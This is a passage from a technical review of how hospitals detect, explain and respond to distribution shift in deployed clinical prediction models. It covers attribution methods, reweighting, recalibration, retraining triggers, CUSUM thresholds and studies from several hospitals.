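Even without labels, staff can still investigate why the classifier's predictions have changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses the branches of a decision tree to attribute a change in the average prediction to changes in the make-up of the population. Each branch point has a probability, such as the share of patients with a fever or the share of feverish patients who are over 65. The method swaps these probabilities between the two windows and calculates Shapley values, as Zhang and colleagues do with causal mechanisms.

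For a single tree, the probabilities explain the whole change. In one example, a tree's average predicted house price was $60,400 higher in high-income areas than in low-income ones. More than half of the difference came from two branch points, where the areas differed in the share of homes with more than six rooms and the share with more than one bedroom.

For a forest, the method analyses each tree separately and selects the one that leaves the smallest part of the change unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the average prediction fell by 25.3 percentage points between two periods. The best tree left 0.4% of this drop unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. The unexplained part can be small even when predictions change substantially within the tree's leaves, because positive and negative changes can cancel. Two trees could also give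 equally complete but different explanations.

SHAPSHIFT needs no labels because it explains changes in a model's average prediction, not its performance. That average can rise even when the model is working perfectly. For example, the average predicted risk of infection should rise as an infection spreads. Like other methods that work without labels, SHAPSHIFT also misses a pure concept shift.

### Tracing a shift to a broken pipeline

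The methods above take the recorded data as given, but a performance drop may come from a software update that changed how a laboratory value reaches the model. Leest and colleagues propose extending the causal graph to the whole machine-learning system. The extended graph includes the features, predictions and decisions, the real-world processes behind them, and the software's settings and operating conditions, such as the model version or the age of a data table.

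After an alarm, a coarse map shows which subsystem's mechanism changed, and so which team should investigate. A detailed map of that subsystem then shows which component changed. If the shift was already present in the raw input, a map of the outside world shows whether a known event could explain it.

Their running example is a company that offers promotions to customers who seem likely to leave. When the ranking of promotions shifts, the coarse map may point to the customer activity data, and the detailed map to parsing errors in the activity logs. The remedy is then to fix the parser, because retraining would fit the model to faulty data.

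The maps can't always distinguish a fault from a real change. Activity counts look equally low whether customers become less active or the logging system loses some of their activity. To tell these cases apart, the company needs a separate record of data quality, such as the number of parsing errors. A fault that no variable on the map represents would still look like a change in the customers. Leest and colleagues illustrate their proposal with scenarios and do not measure how often it finds the right cause. Such faults do occur in practice, as with the readmission model, but confirming the cause in that case took a manual check.

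### Error rates, intervals and rankings

The methods differ in how much they reveal about their own reliability.

| Method | Result | Statement of error |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Three parts of the change in loss | Standard errors and confidence intervals for each part |
| Zhang and colleagues | One number per mechanism | None, only point estimates |
| SHIFT | Affected subgroups and possible explanations | Limited chance of a false alarm about a subgroup or of discarding the true explanation |
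| SGShift and SGShift-A | Ranked features with a correction | No limit on false discoveries |
| SGShift-K | Selected features | Limited expected share of false discoveries |
| SHAPSHIFT | One number per branch point | Share of the change left unexplained, which does not measure sampling error |
| Causal system maps | Suspected subsystem or component | Depends on the attribution method used with the map |

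The intervals of Cai and colleagues and the error limits of SHIFT are large-sample approximations. The intervals also assume independent cases within each window, so errors that cluster on a ward would make them too narrow. Where a method gives only point estimates, staff can resample the patients in both windows, repeat the attribution several hundred times and check whether the same mechanism still ranks first. Cai and colleagues found that such resampling gave standard errors similar to those from their theory. But resampling measures only the effect of chance, so it would not reveal a wrong graph, which would cause the same error in every repeat.

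## Choosing a response from the diagnosis

A diagnosis is useful if it leads hospital staff to a better response than they would otherwise have chosen. The table matches each diagnosis with the response it supports.

| Diagnosis | Response | What the staff need |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty data feed, or a change in how staff record a variable | Repair the pipeline | A record of data quality, or a manual check |
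| Changed inputs, with the loss still within tolerance | Keep the model | Labels, or a trustworthy estimate of the loss |
| Covariate shift towards patients the old data cover | Reweight the old data and refit | Estimated density ratios |
| Label shift | Correct for the new class proportions | The new proportions and calibrated probabilities |
| Good ranking of patients but wrong probabilities | Recalibrate | Some new labels |
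| Concept shift | Retrain | New labels and the date of the change |
| Patients unlike any in the old data | Collect data | Time and labels |
| Possibly excessive loss, with no repair ready | Abstain, or hand over to a person | People to take the cases |

### Repairing the data or keeping the model

The data feed is the first thing to check, because if it is faulty, most other responses would fit the model to bad values. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates part of this check. It flags a feature if its mean or variance moves more than three standard deviations from its baseline, if too many values are missing, or if the feature freezes at one value. In a test that replaced every feature with random values from its normal range, the software caught 99.9% of the corrupted records, because it also tests how much each feature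 changes from one record to the next. It caught only 0.5% when the corruption was designed to evade it by changing the units of some values and deleting others. Changed units are a realistic fault, so a feed that passes such a check may still be faulty.

If the feed is sound and the loss is within tolerance, the staff can keep the model. For example, Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, tested a fraud model on a public dataset of 590,000 payments. Between the first and second halves of the data, 190 of 428 features shifted significantly, but the model showed no consistent loss of performance.

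### Importance weights

Under covariate shift, the staff can still use old labelled patients, but they have to reweight them. A patient with inputs x gets the importance weight w(x) = P_new(x)/P_old(x), a density ratio that WATCH also uses. Because P(Y|X) hasn't changed, the expected loss on new patients equals the average of w(x) times the loss on old ones. The staff can therefore use these weights to estimate the new error rate or to refit the model.

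Unequal weights waste data. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the WATCH example, 100 of the 400 reference patients have a weight of 3 and the other 300 have a weight of 1/3, so their effective size is 400²/933, or about 171. In the previous section's example of poor overlap, where each older patient counts 50 times, 1,000 reference patients have an effective size of only about 40. Estimating the ratios adds more error, and with high-dimensional inputs such as images, most of the weight can fall on a few cases.

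Reweighting can improve a model that is too simple to fit both age groups well, because it improves the fit for the group that is now larger at the expense of the other. It does little for a model that already predicts as well as the inputs allow at every age. In that case, older patients are harder to diagnose from those inputs, and the hospital needs a more informative test or a doctor's review.

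### New class proportions and recalibration

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the correction without any retraining:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If the prevalence of infection rises from 10% to 30%, the prior odds rise from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. A prediction of 0.20 has odds of 0.25, which become 0.96 after multiplying by this factor, so the corrected prediction is 0.49. With more than two classes, the staff multiply each class probability by P_new(y)/P_old(y) and rescale the results to sum to 1. The old probabilities must be well calibrated, or their errors will carry over into the corrected ones.

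The same correction does harm when applied to another kind of shift. In the fever example from the section on types of shift, the share of patients with a fever rose from 27% to 41%, and three explanations fitted equally well. If the staff assume label shift, they estimate a prevalence of 30% and apply the correction above. The table shows the result for a patient with a fever. The last row assumes that the prevalence is still 10% and that 90% of infected patients still have a fever.

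| Real cause | True probability of infection | Original prediction | Corrected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Covariate shift | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Concept shift | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 0.5, the correction makes them treat 41 patients in 100. Under the concept shift, 32 of those 41 have no infection. A few dozen test results from feverish patients would have been enough to distinguish an infection rate of 0.66 from one of 0.22.

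Recalibration uses new labels to fit a slope and an intercept:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Prior correction is the special case with b = 1 and a equal to the logarithm of the ratio of prior odds, here 1.35. Recalibration can correct probabilities that are uniformly too high or too low, but if b is positive, it can't change how the model ranks patients by risk. Suppose the classifier gives every patient a probability of 0.10 or 0.90, and the concept shift in the running example swaps the label probabilities for one patient in eight. Recalibration would change 0.90 to 0.80, which is right on average, but every yes-or-no prediction would stay the same and the error rate would remain 0.20.

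### Choosing the retraining window

Retraining can repair that concept shift if enough of the training data come from after it. If the staff retrain on the latest 2,000 patients five days after the shift, only 500 of those patients will have arrived since it. In the group whose label probabilities swapped, three quarters of the patients will still follow the old rule, so the new model will make the same predictions as the old one. If the staff instead train only on the 500 patients who arrived after the shift, about 62 will be from the affected group, which may be enough to learn the change if the inputs identify that group.

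The staff therefore need to know when the change began. The last time the CUSUM statistic was zero gives a single estimate of that date. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) shows how to construct a confidence set for the date once any chosen detector has raised an alarm. A window that starts at the latest date in the set is unlikely to include data from before the change, but it contains fewer cases. A confidence set does not help if the alarm was false, because no change occurred.

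Sadeghian and colleagues start the window at the estimated change and retrain once 70% of a planned 2,700 cases have labels. Labels arrive 800 predictions late, so this takes at least 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 predictions, or 27 days at the hospital. The new model then learns from about 1,890 cases, while the simpler policies in their comparison train on 2,700. The smaller training set hurt performance on a stream of airline delays, where the decision tree needed a lot of data. Keeping the old model and learning only a correction, as SGShift does, can reduce the number of new labels needed.

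An alarm is not always the best trigger for retraining. Dasari compared three triggers on synthetic streams of 10,000 cases, with the shift at case 5,000 and a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrains. The model stayed frozen between retrains. The table gives its accuracy after the shift.

| Trigger | Abrupt shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
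| Error rate above a threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| ADWIN alarm | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never retrain | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The error threshold wasted most of its allotted retrains on noise before the shift, and ADWIN often missed gradual shifts. The fixed schedule had an advantage because the shift came at the midpoint, when it always had about half its retrains left. When the model also updated itself after every case, all four policies scored about 0.77, so the choice of trigger hardly mattered. That result depends on a linear model and on immediate labels, which many hospitals don't have.

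A retraining schedule also has to allow for how long retraining takes. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was scheduled every 500 cases, but each new model took 520 cases to train and deploy. A retrain couldn't start until the previous one had finished, so half of the planned retrains never happened.

### Collecting data and handing over cases

When new patients resemble none of the old ones, neither weights nor a prior correction can supply the missing information. Staff can label this unfamiliar group faster by testing it directly. If the group makes up 10% of patients, 1,000 random tests would label about 100 of its members, whereas 1,000 targeted tests could label 1,000. But the targeted sample does not represent all patients, so the hospital should also test a small random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

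In the meantime, a person may have to take over some cases. The system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) decides when to hand cases over using an upper bound on the current error rate, calculated from randomly chosen labels. While the bound is below a limit, the system chooses among actions that need few resources, such as recalibration. When the bound exceeds the limit, it hands cases to a person and schedules a return to an earlier model or a full retrain.

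The bound makes this rule cautious when labels are scarce. Suppose the hospital's limit is 0.20 and the classifier is wrong about 10 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of 0.22 for a single check, so the system would hand over cases even though the error rate is probably normal. At an observed rate of 0.10, certifying the classifier takes at least 150 labels, and more if the bound must hold under continuous checking.

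Among the actions that need few resources, the choice depends on how probable each type of shift is. The expected net benefit of an action is the sum of its benefits under each type, weighted by these probabilities, minus the resources it uses, measured in the same units. For example, suppose adapting the model to unlabelled data gains 3 units under covariate shift, loses 2 under concept shift and uses 1 unit of resources. Recalibration gains 0.5 under both and uses 0.2. If covariate shift has a probability of 0.9, adaptation is better, with a net benefit of 1.5 against 0.3. At a probability of 0.6, adaptation has no net benefit, so recalibration is better. An uncertain diagnosis therefore favours a response that works tolerably under several explanations.

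On a stream of tissue images from several hospitals, adding the bound reduced safety violations from 7 to 0 and recovery time from 98 steps to 62, but it raised the total cost from 18.7 to 24.6. Both versions used the same probabilities for the types of shift, so this comparison is evidence for the bound but not for the diagnosis.

### Oda's comparison of five policies

Oda tested whether knowing the type of shift leads to better responses. His typed policy used the two-axis monitor, retraining the model after a "real" alarm and keeping it after a "virtual" one. The table shows average accuracy over ten random seeds on his synthetic streams. SEA and STAGGER contain concept shifts.

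| Policy | Labels spent on covariate shift | Accuracy, covariate shift | Accuracy, STAGGER | Accuracy, SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed response | 0 | 0.894 | 0.862 | 0.917 |
| Always retrain | 2,000 | 0.896 | 0.862 | 0.917 |
| Retrain once at the known change | 0 | 0.894 | 0.846 | 0.923 |
| Always reweight | 0 | 0.894 | 0.604 | 0.867 |
| Never adapt | 0 | 0.894 | 0.604 | 0.867 |

The typed policy matched constant retraining on the concept shifts. On the covariate shift it used no labels, while constant retraining used 2,000 to get two more correct predictions per thousand.

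Much of this result follows from the design. The policies received the same alarms, and the monitor identified every shift type correctly, so the typed policy did the same thing as constant retraining on a concept shift. Oda also assumed that each retrain requires 2,000 labels. The table leaves out the stream labels that his monitor needs to tell the types apart. If a hospital receives every label anyway, the typed policy reduces computing time and the risk of a bad update, but it doesn't save labels. Oda assumed that reweighting leaves the deployed predictor unchanged, so the "always reweight" row doesn't test reweighting.

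The experiment therefore shows the value of a correct diagnosis when retraining is expensive, but it can't show how much a hospital would lose from wrong diagnoses on messier data.

### How often attribution has improved a repair

Only a few experiments use an attribution to choose a repair and then measure the result, and the attribution methods' developers ran them. The previous section described most of these experiments, including those with the missing education variable in the employment model and the older patients added to the intensive-care model. Many compare the repaired model only with the unrepaired one, which doesn't show that the attribution was necessary, because ordinary retraining might have worked as well.

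The insurance model studied by Singh and colleagues allows a more useful comparison. In the subgroup that the shift had hurt most, full retraining raised the AUC from 59.0 to 67.3 and the targeted update raised it to 67.7, so the attribution made almost no difference there. In another subgroup, which full retraining had harmed, the AUC was 66.4 with the targeted update and 41.8 with full retraining. But the confidence intervals are very wide, at 47 to 84 and 25 to 59, and Singh and colleagues chose that subgroup because full retraining had done badly in it, which favours the targeted update.

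Lyu and colleagues provide evidence that responses fail when they assume the wrong kind of shift. On three medical datasets with natural shifts, their sparse corrections recovered 90% of the lost performance. Importance weighting for covariate shift never recovered more than 15% and sometimes made the model worse, while importance weighting for label shift recovered less than 25% on average. Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither kind of shift explains the losses, but they also suspect that the samples were too small for the weighting. The sparse corrections also had an advantage because they learned from new labels.

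There is thus almost no independent evidence. A convincing test would give two teams the same failing models and the same number of labels, let only one team see the attributions, and compare the repaired models on later data.

### Setting the alarm threshold from costs

A hospital can derive the alarm threshold from what a false alarm and a day of delay cost it. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, c the cost of each prediction made between a shift and its alarm, and q the probability that a shift begins at any given prediction. With an average run length of γ, false alarms cost about F/γ per prediction. For CUSUM, the delay is about (log γ)/D, so delays cost about qc(log γ)/D per prediction. The total is lowest when

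γ = F·D / (q·c)

The best average run length grows in proportion to the harm a false alarm causes and shrinks as shifts become more common or more harmful.

In the running example, D is 0.0444. If each wrong prediction incurs a loss of 1 unit, the shift adds an average loss of 0.10 units per prediction. Suppose such a shift occurs once a year, or once in 36,500 predictions. The table compares two responses, with thresholds and delays based on the earlier CUSUM figures.

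| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Best average run length | CUSUM threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse checks some records | 1 error | 162 days | 6.1 | 120 predictions |
| Staff withdraw the classifier | 50 errors | 22 years | 10.0 | 210 predictions |

Tolerating more false alarms would prevent few errors, even though the second run length looks extreme. The stricter threshold adds about 90 predictions to the delay, which means nine extra errors a year, compared with 50 from a single false alarm. The estimates also needn't be precise. If the staff misjudge F by a factor of ten, the delay changes by only 52 predictions, or about five errors per shift.

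Late labels don't change the best threshold, because they add the same delay at every threshold. On streams with clustered errors, the staff would have to replay past data to find the threshold that gives the desired γ.

A similar calculation applies to retraining. One policy that Sadeghian and colleagues tested retrains only if the lost accuracy, multiplied by the expected number of predictions until the next shift, exceeds a threshold that reflects how expensive a retrain is. In the running example, this product is 0.10 × 36,500 = 3,650 errors, so retraining would be worthwhile at nearly any realistic price. They estimated the time to the next shift from the average interval between alarms, with a minimum of 2,700 predictions. At that minimum, a threshold of 1,000 errors requires an accuracy loss of 0.37. With this threshold, the policy almost stopped retraining on two streams, and its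 accuracy there fell to 0.425 and 0.254.

### Keeping responses reversible

The staff should be able to undo any response to a diagnosis, because the diagnosis can be wrong. For example, the forecasting adapter described earlier greatly amplified an error by responding automatically to alarms. A prior correction or recalibration is easy to remove because the original model stays intact. After retraining, the hospital can return to the old model only if it has saved that model with its settings and reference sample.

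Sadeghian and colleagues test each new model with a canary release, which first exposes only part of the traffic to it. The new model handles 20% of cases until 300 labels arrive, then all cases until 600 more arrive. If its accuracy falls below the old model's by more than a set margin, the system restores the old one. Final approval depends on the cases where exactly one model is right. If the new model alone is right n₁ times and the old one alone n₂ times, the system computes

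z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

and requires z to be at least 1. With 40 cases against 28, z is 1.46 and the new model stays.

This protection had mixed results in testing. When a retrain counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 streams, because the canary often rejected or delayed useful models. On the stream with subtle corruption, where rollback should have helped most, the system restored an old model after the corruption began in 22 of 30 runs but still made far more errors than simple retraining. The gap was similar on the uncorrupted version of the stream, so corruption was not its main cause. The complete framework, which also withholds some retrains, beat constant retraining, alarm-triggered retraining and no response on four streams, but only when a retrain counted as the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of errors or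 more.

The canary is also slow. It adds about 3,700 predictions to the 2,690 needed before retraining, which brings the total to 64 days at the hospital. The hospital can avoid much of this wait if every patient receives a confirmatory test whatever the classifier predicts. The new model can then run silently alongside the old one on all 100 patients a day. This gives 300 paired comparisons before the new model affects anyone's care, and collecting them takes three days instead of 15, plus the wait for labels.

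## Evidence from hospitals

Real hospitals seldom have the round numbers, known date of shift or mostly same-day labels of the hospital in the running example. Most studies of monitoring in hospitals replay old records as if they were arriving live, and fewer report on monitors in daily use.

### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

COVID-19, which no model had been trained to recognize, began to appear on chest X-rays in March 2020 and gave researchers a large natural shift with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) used this shift to test detectors that need no labels. The dataset contained 239,235 X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between January 2016 and December 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network predicted which of 14 findings each image showed. A program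 extracted the reference findings used to score it from the radiologists' written reports.

The first detector compared images using 512-number summaries from an autoencoder. The second compared the classifier's 14 outputs, as black-box shift detection does, and the third combined both methods. All three used the maximum mean discrepancy to measure the difference. In the COVID-19 test, each comparison used 500 images from a 30-day window and 500 from an earlier window, with 30 days between the two windows.

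The combined detector found both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each with a delay, as expected with a 30-day window. The model's average AUROC (the ranking measure called AUC earlier, here scaled from 0 to 1) barely changed throughout.

It is less clear what the detector responded to. Patients with other diseases stayed away from the hospital in the same weeks, so the alarm may reflect their absence as much as the arrival of new patients. Kore and colleagues also did not correct for multiple comparisons, so some of the low p-values may be due to chance.

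Kore and colleagues then created shifts of known size by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 images with images from a single group. The combined detector found the shift when 5% of the sample was replaced with images of patients aged 18–35, but for patients aged 65 or over, 30% had to be replaced. They call this a hint of inequity, since such a detector might protect some groups better than others.

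Part of the gap comes from how Kore and colleagues measured the shifts. Patients aged 18–35 made up 6% of the population, so a 5% replacement raises their share to about 11%. Patients aged 65 or over made up 62%, so a 30% replacement raises their share to about 73%. These changes are similar in size relative to the ordinary spread of each group's share, at 0.20 and 0.24 standard deviations. By the same calculation, added outpatients should be easier to detect than added inpatients, but the researchers found the opposite. The contents of the images evidently matter too, and the researchers leave the cause open.

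### How long it takes to collect enough images

Sample size made a large difference. When Kore and colleagues added male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1 with samples of 500 images. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once men had replaced 40% of the sample.

The Mississauga hospitals produced about 131 usable X-rays a day. The table shows how long it would take to collect each of the two sample sizes there and at a hypothetical small hospital that takes 10 X-rays a day.

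| Recent images needed | Mississauga, 131 a day | Small hospital, 10 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 days | 50 days |
| 4,000 | 31 days | 400 days |

The small hospital would need more than a year to collect the 4,000 unlabelled images required to run the larger test once. A CUSUM on labelled errors needs about 110 predictions to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.10 to 0.20, so waiting for the larger test would be better only if labels were very late or very expensive.

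The hospital records age and sex, so it doesn't need an image test to detect changes in them. If half of the patients were men, replacing 40% of the patients with men would raise the share of men to 70%. With 500 patients in each sample, comparing the two shares would show a difference of more than six standard errors. Image tests are more useful for changes that nobody records. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease. Its developers may validate it on patients from many sites, and hospitals with poorer cameras may then become its main users. The variables that define such a subgroup are often missing from the records.

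### Two readings of a flat AUROC

If the AUROC is reliable, the COVID-19 shift did not harm the model, and an alarm would have wasted staff time. A monitor of harmful shift, as Podkopaev and Ramdas define it, should not have raised one. Kore and colleagues think it more likely that the AUROC is too insensitive to show harm, which would make the alarm a reason to look more closely.

The second reading has some support. The reported AUROC is an average over 14 findings, so a fall of 0.14 in one of them lowers it by only 0.01. In the experiments that changed the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for single findings were more sensitive but also very noisy. AUROC also depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the model began to overstate every patient's risk by the same factor, its AUROC would not change. Kore and colleagues also checked the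 Brier score, which penalises such errors, but it was hardly more sensitive, perhaps because the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

The labels are another weakness. The labelling program predates the pandemic, so COVID-19 is not one of its 14 findings, and a model that reported only "lung opacity" could still be scored as correct. The program might also make different mistakes when radiologists start to describe a new disease.

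Even with correct labels, staff can misjudge a model's error rate if they always sample the same mix of patients. Kore and colleagues imagine a hospital that checks 90 men and 10 women a month and finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If the population changes to 90% women but the monthly sample stays the same, the measured rate stays at 9% while the true rate rises to about 19%. They print 9.8% and 23%, but these figures do not follow from their counts. An alarm on the inputs would alert staff that the sample needs to change.

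The study can't determine which reading is right for COVID-19. That would require radiologists' own labels for a random sample of X-rays from after the alarm, scored separately for each finding. Kore and colleagues suggest using alarms to trigger this kind of labelling, which would be too expensive to do all the time.

### Shifts and repairs at seven Toronto hospitals

Other shifts that researchers detected without labels did come with a loss of performance. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to seven hospitals in Toronto between 2010 and 2020. Their neural network predicted every day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Their detector also applied the maximum mean discrepancy to the model's outputs. They chose this combination because it did best on artificial shifts.

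It detected a shift for patients who arrived from nursing homes or other acute-care institutions, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It detected no shift between men and women, or when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive version of a third test, troponin. For the pandemic, comparing the whole period with earlier years revealed no shift, because pooling several months diluted a change that lasted only weeks. A rolling 14-day window revealed a shift in April 2020, during the first wave.

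The losses depended on the patient group and the measure. After the change in D-dimer testing, AUROC fell by 0.09 among patients with circulatory disease. When a model from community hospitals was used at academic hospitals, AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 for younger patients. But for the younger patients, the area under the precision–recall curve, which reacts more strongly to false alerts when deaths are rare, fell by 0.26. Staff who watched only AUROC would have concluded that the model had improved for these patients. This supports Kore's second reading, although with so many groups and measures, some of the differences could be due to chance.

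In a simulated deployment from March 2019 to August 2020, Subasri and colleagues then updated the model whenever they detected a shift, which worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. The best version trained on the latest 60 days of data, which left time for labels to arrive, and tested for shift on 1,000 hospital stays at a significance level of 0.01. Training for longer made the model lose patterns it had learned earlier. The team tried many settings and report the best, so the result is probably somewhat too favourable.

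They report that updating raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with a model that never changed. This figure is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, which is close to guessing. But the original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five diagnostic groups for which they give a value. The experiment is reasonable evidence that updating helped, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

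Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by about 0.04 at both community and academic hospitals. But fine-tuning the model on more and more data from community hospitals made it steadily worse at academic ones, so an update that repairs a model at one site can damage it at another.

### A leukaemia monitor in live use

*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson et al., 2025) describes a monitor that a Mayo Clinic laboratory runs on real cases. After treatment for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a few cancer cells may remain among a million normal ones. A neural network classifies each cell in a sample, and a technologist reviews and corrects the result.

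The input monitor takes 10,000 random cells from each sample, compresses their measurements with principal component analysis, and then reconstructs the measurements. Cells unlike those in the training data have larger reconstruction errors. The monitor raises an alert if a sample's reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations from the training average. The laboratory declares a shift only if at least five samples on the same day trigger alerts in the same direction.

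The monitor worked well as a detector of unusual patients. From May to November 2024, it raised alerts on 26 of 874 samples (about 3%), and the laboratory never declared a shift. Seventeen of the alerts came from patients with a large amount of leukaemia, which was rare in the training data. The other nine came from other lymphomas or cells with unusual markers.

The formal criterion is a much weaker test for a lasting shift. The laboratory processes about seven samples per working day, so a shift has to push most of the day's samples out of range. If a change in reagents raised the alert rate tenfold, from 3% to 30%, the chance of five or more alerts in seven samples would be only about 3% a day, with an expected wait of about 35 working days. A CUSUM on the same alerts, set to run for an average of at least 10,000 samples (more than five years) before a false alarm, would detect the change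 in about 20 samples, or three days. The absence of any day that met the criterion is therefore weak evidence that the process was stable.

The technologists' corrections provide labels for every sample. Measured against these labels, the network alone found 97% of positive samples but wrongly flagged 41% of negative ones. It missed 13 positive samples, 12 of which had markers unlike those of typical leukaemia cells. The 17 alerts for heavy leukaemia were probably for samples that the network classified correctly, so at least four of the 13 missed samples probably raised no alert. Seheult and colleagues plot these error rates on a dashboard but have not set a threshold for action.

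They do have a threshold for mistakes that the technologist doesn't catch. Every six months, senior staff re-examine 84 of about 444 negative results and investigate if more than one is wrong. They found one. If 5% of the negative results were wrong, this rule would trigger an investigation about 95% of the time, though the mistakes could be six months old by then. If 2% were wrong, it would fail to trigger one nearly half the time.

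### A simulated service at two hospital trusts

Hospitals often buy their models from vendors and can't inspect them. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for such models at two British hospital trusts. Each trust processes its own images and shares only summary results. The researchers ran two commercial chest X-ray products on old images, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

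FAMOS includes a detector for unusual images, which flagged 78 of 898. Most of these had a visible problem, such as poor positioning or an implant. But the detector sets its threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images, so it would flag nearly a tenth of them regardless of their quality. Judging the detector would also require knowing how many unflagged images had such problems.

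FAMOS also follows how often each product reports each finding, using a risk-adjusted CUSUM. A regression on age and sex first gives the probability p that the product will report the finding for a given patient. The chart then adds up log-likelihood ratios for a change that multiplies the odds of a report by R:

z = y log R − log(1 − p + Rp)

Here y is 1 if the product reports the finding and 0 otherwise. When the chart is set to detect a doubling of the odds (R = 2), a report adds 0.60 if p was 0.10 but only 0.36 if p was 0.40, so reports count for less in patients who were more likely to have the finding. A second chart uses R = 0.5 to detect a fall in the odds.

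Four charts signalled a change, three for one product and one for the other. Each chart's threshold gives it a false-alarm probability of about 5% over the study, with no correction for the number of charts. If the two products together covered 40 findings, there would be 80 charts, and about four false alarms would be expected by chance. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. They introduced no artificial shift, so the study can't show how often the charts would detect a real one.

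The third part tracks how often radiology staff accept a product's output. The modelled acceptance rate stayed level at the first site and rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions at the second. No individual reader's chart crossed its limits. The readers at the second site may have learned when to trust the product or may have stopped checking it carefully, and the hospital can't tell which without independent labels. A hospital that uses accepted outputs as its labels would record either change as an improvement in accuracy.

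The first two parts of the study have results for only one site because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days and the researchers extracted the second site's data too late. A monitor that may take months to detect a shift needs to keep its data for longer than that.

### How treatment hides the outcome

Even a perfectly recorded outcome can be the wrong label. A model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, doctors give antibiotics, and the patient stays well. The prediction may have been right, but it appears in the record as a false alarm.

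*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the direction of this bias. If doctors mostly treat the patients the model flags, the share of flagged patients who develop the condition looks too low. The share of unflagged patients who stay well looks too high, because treatment also prevents some cases the model missed.

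The next table uses invented figures for a treatment that prevents two thirds of cases.

| Situation | Flagged patients who would fall ill untreated | Flagged patients treated | Flagged patients who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, which doctors ignore | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| Same model, which doctors now trust | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Worse model, which doctors no longer trust | 30% | 0% | 30% |

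Between the first two rows, the model's measured precision halves although the model is as good as before, so a monitor would raise a false alarm. Between the last two rows, the model's actual precision halves, but its measured precision doesn't change.

Other responses to a prediction bias the label in the opposite direction, making the prediction more likely to come true. Feng and colleagues note that a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients because a model has marked them as likely to return.

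### Tests that allow for treatment

Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes altered by treatment, but their overall error rate does not represent that of all patients, because most of them have low predicted risks. It also changes whenever doctors change whom they treat. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, avoids these problems by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, 60% of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 0.60 should fall ill, however many such patients doctors leave untreated.

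This works if doctors decide whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded variables. In practice, they also see how ill a patient looks. Suppose that, among patients with a predicted risk of 0.60, they treat those who look sickest, and only 50% of the rest fall ill. That figure is ten percentage points too low for the whole group, but if the bias stays constant, it doesn't affect comparisons over time. A fall from 50% to 35% among the untreated still means a fall of 15 points among all patients with that predicted risk. So the method requires only that the bias be absent or constant.

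The detector is a form of CUSUM. In its simplest version, it adds up the differences between each untreated patient's outcome y and the probability p̂ expected from earlier patients, and takes the largest total over all possible starting times k:

C_t = max over k of |Σ (y_i − p̂_i)|, summed from i = k to t

To set the threshold, a simulation draws new outcomes for the same patients as if nothing had changed. This accounts for changes in the mix of untreated patients. The user chooses the probability of at least one false alarm over a fixed monitoring period. The method achieves this probability only approximately, and in simulations false alarms were too frequent when the initial sample of normal data was small.

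In further simulations, a shift confined to high-risk patients took much longer to detect when doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, because few of those patients were left untreated. When doctors began to rely more on their own judgement just as the model deteriorated, the bias changed and hid part of the shift, and power fell by 30%. Regular retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 observations after a large shift, and after a small shift it often repaired the model before the detector had enough evidence to raise an alarm.

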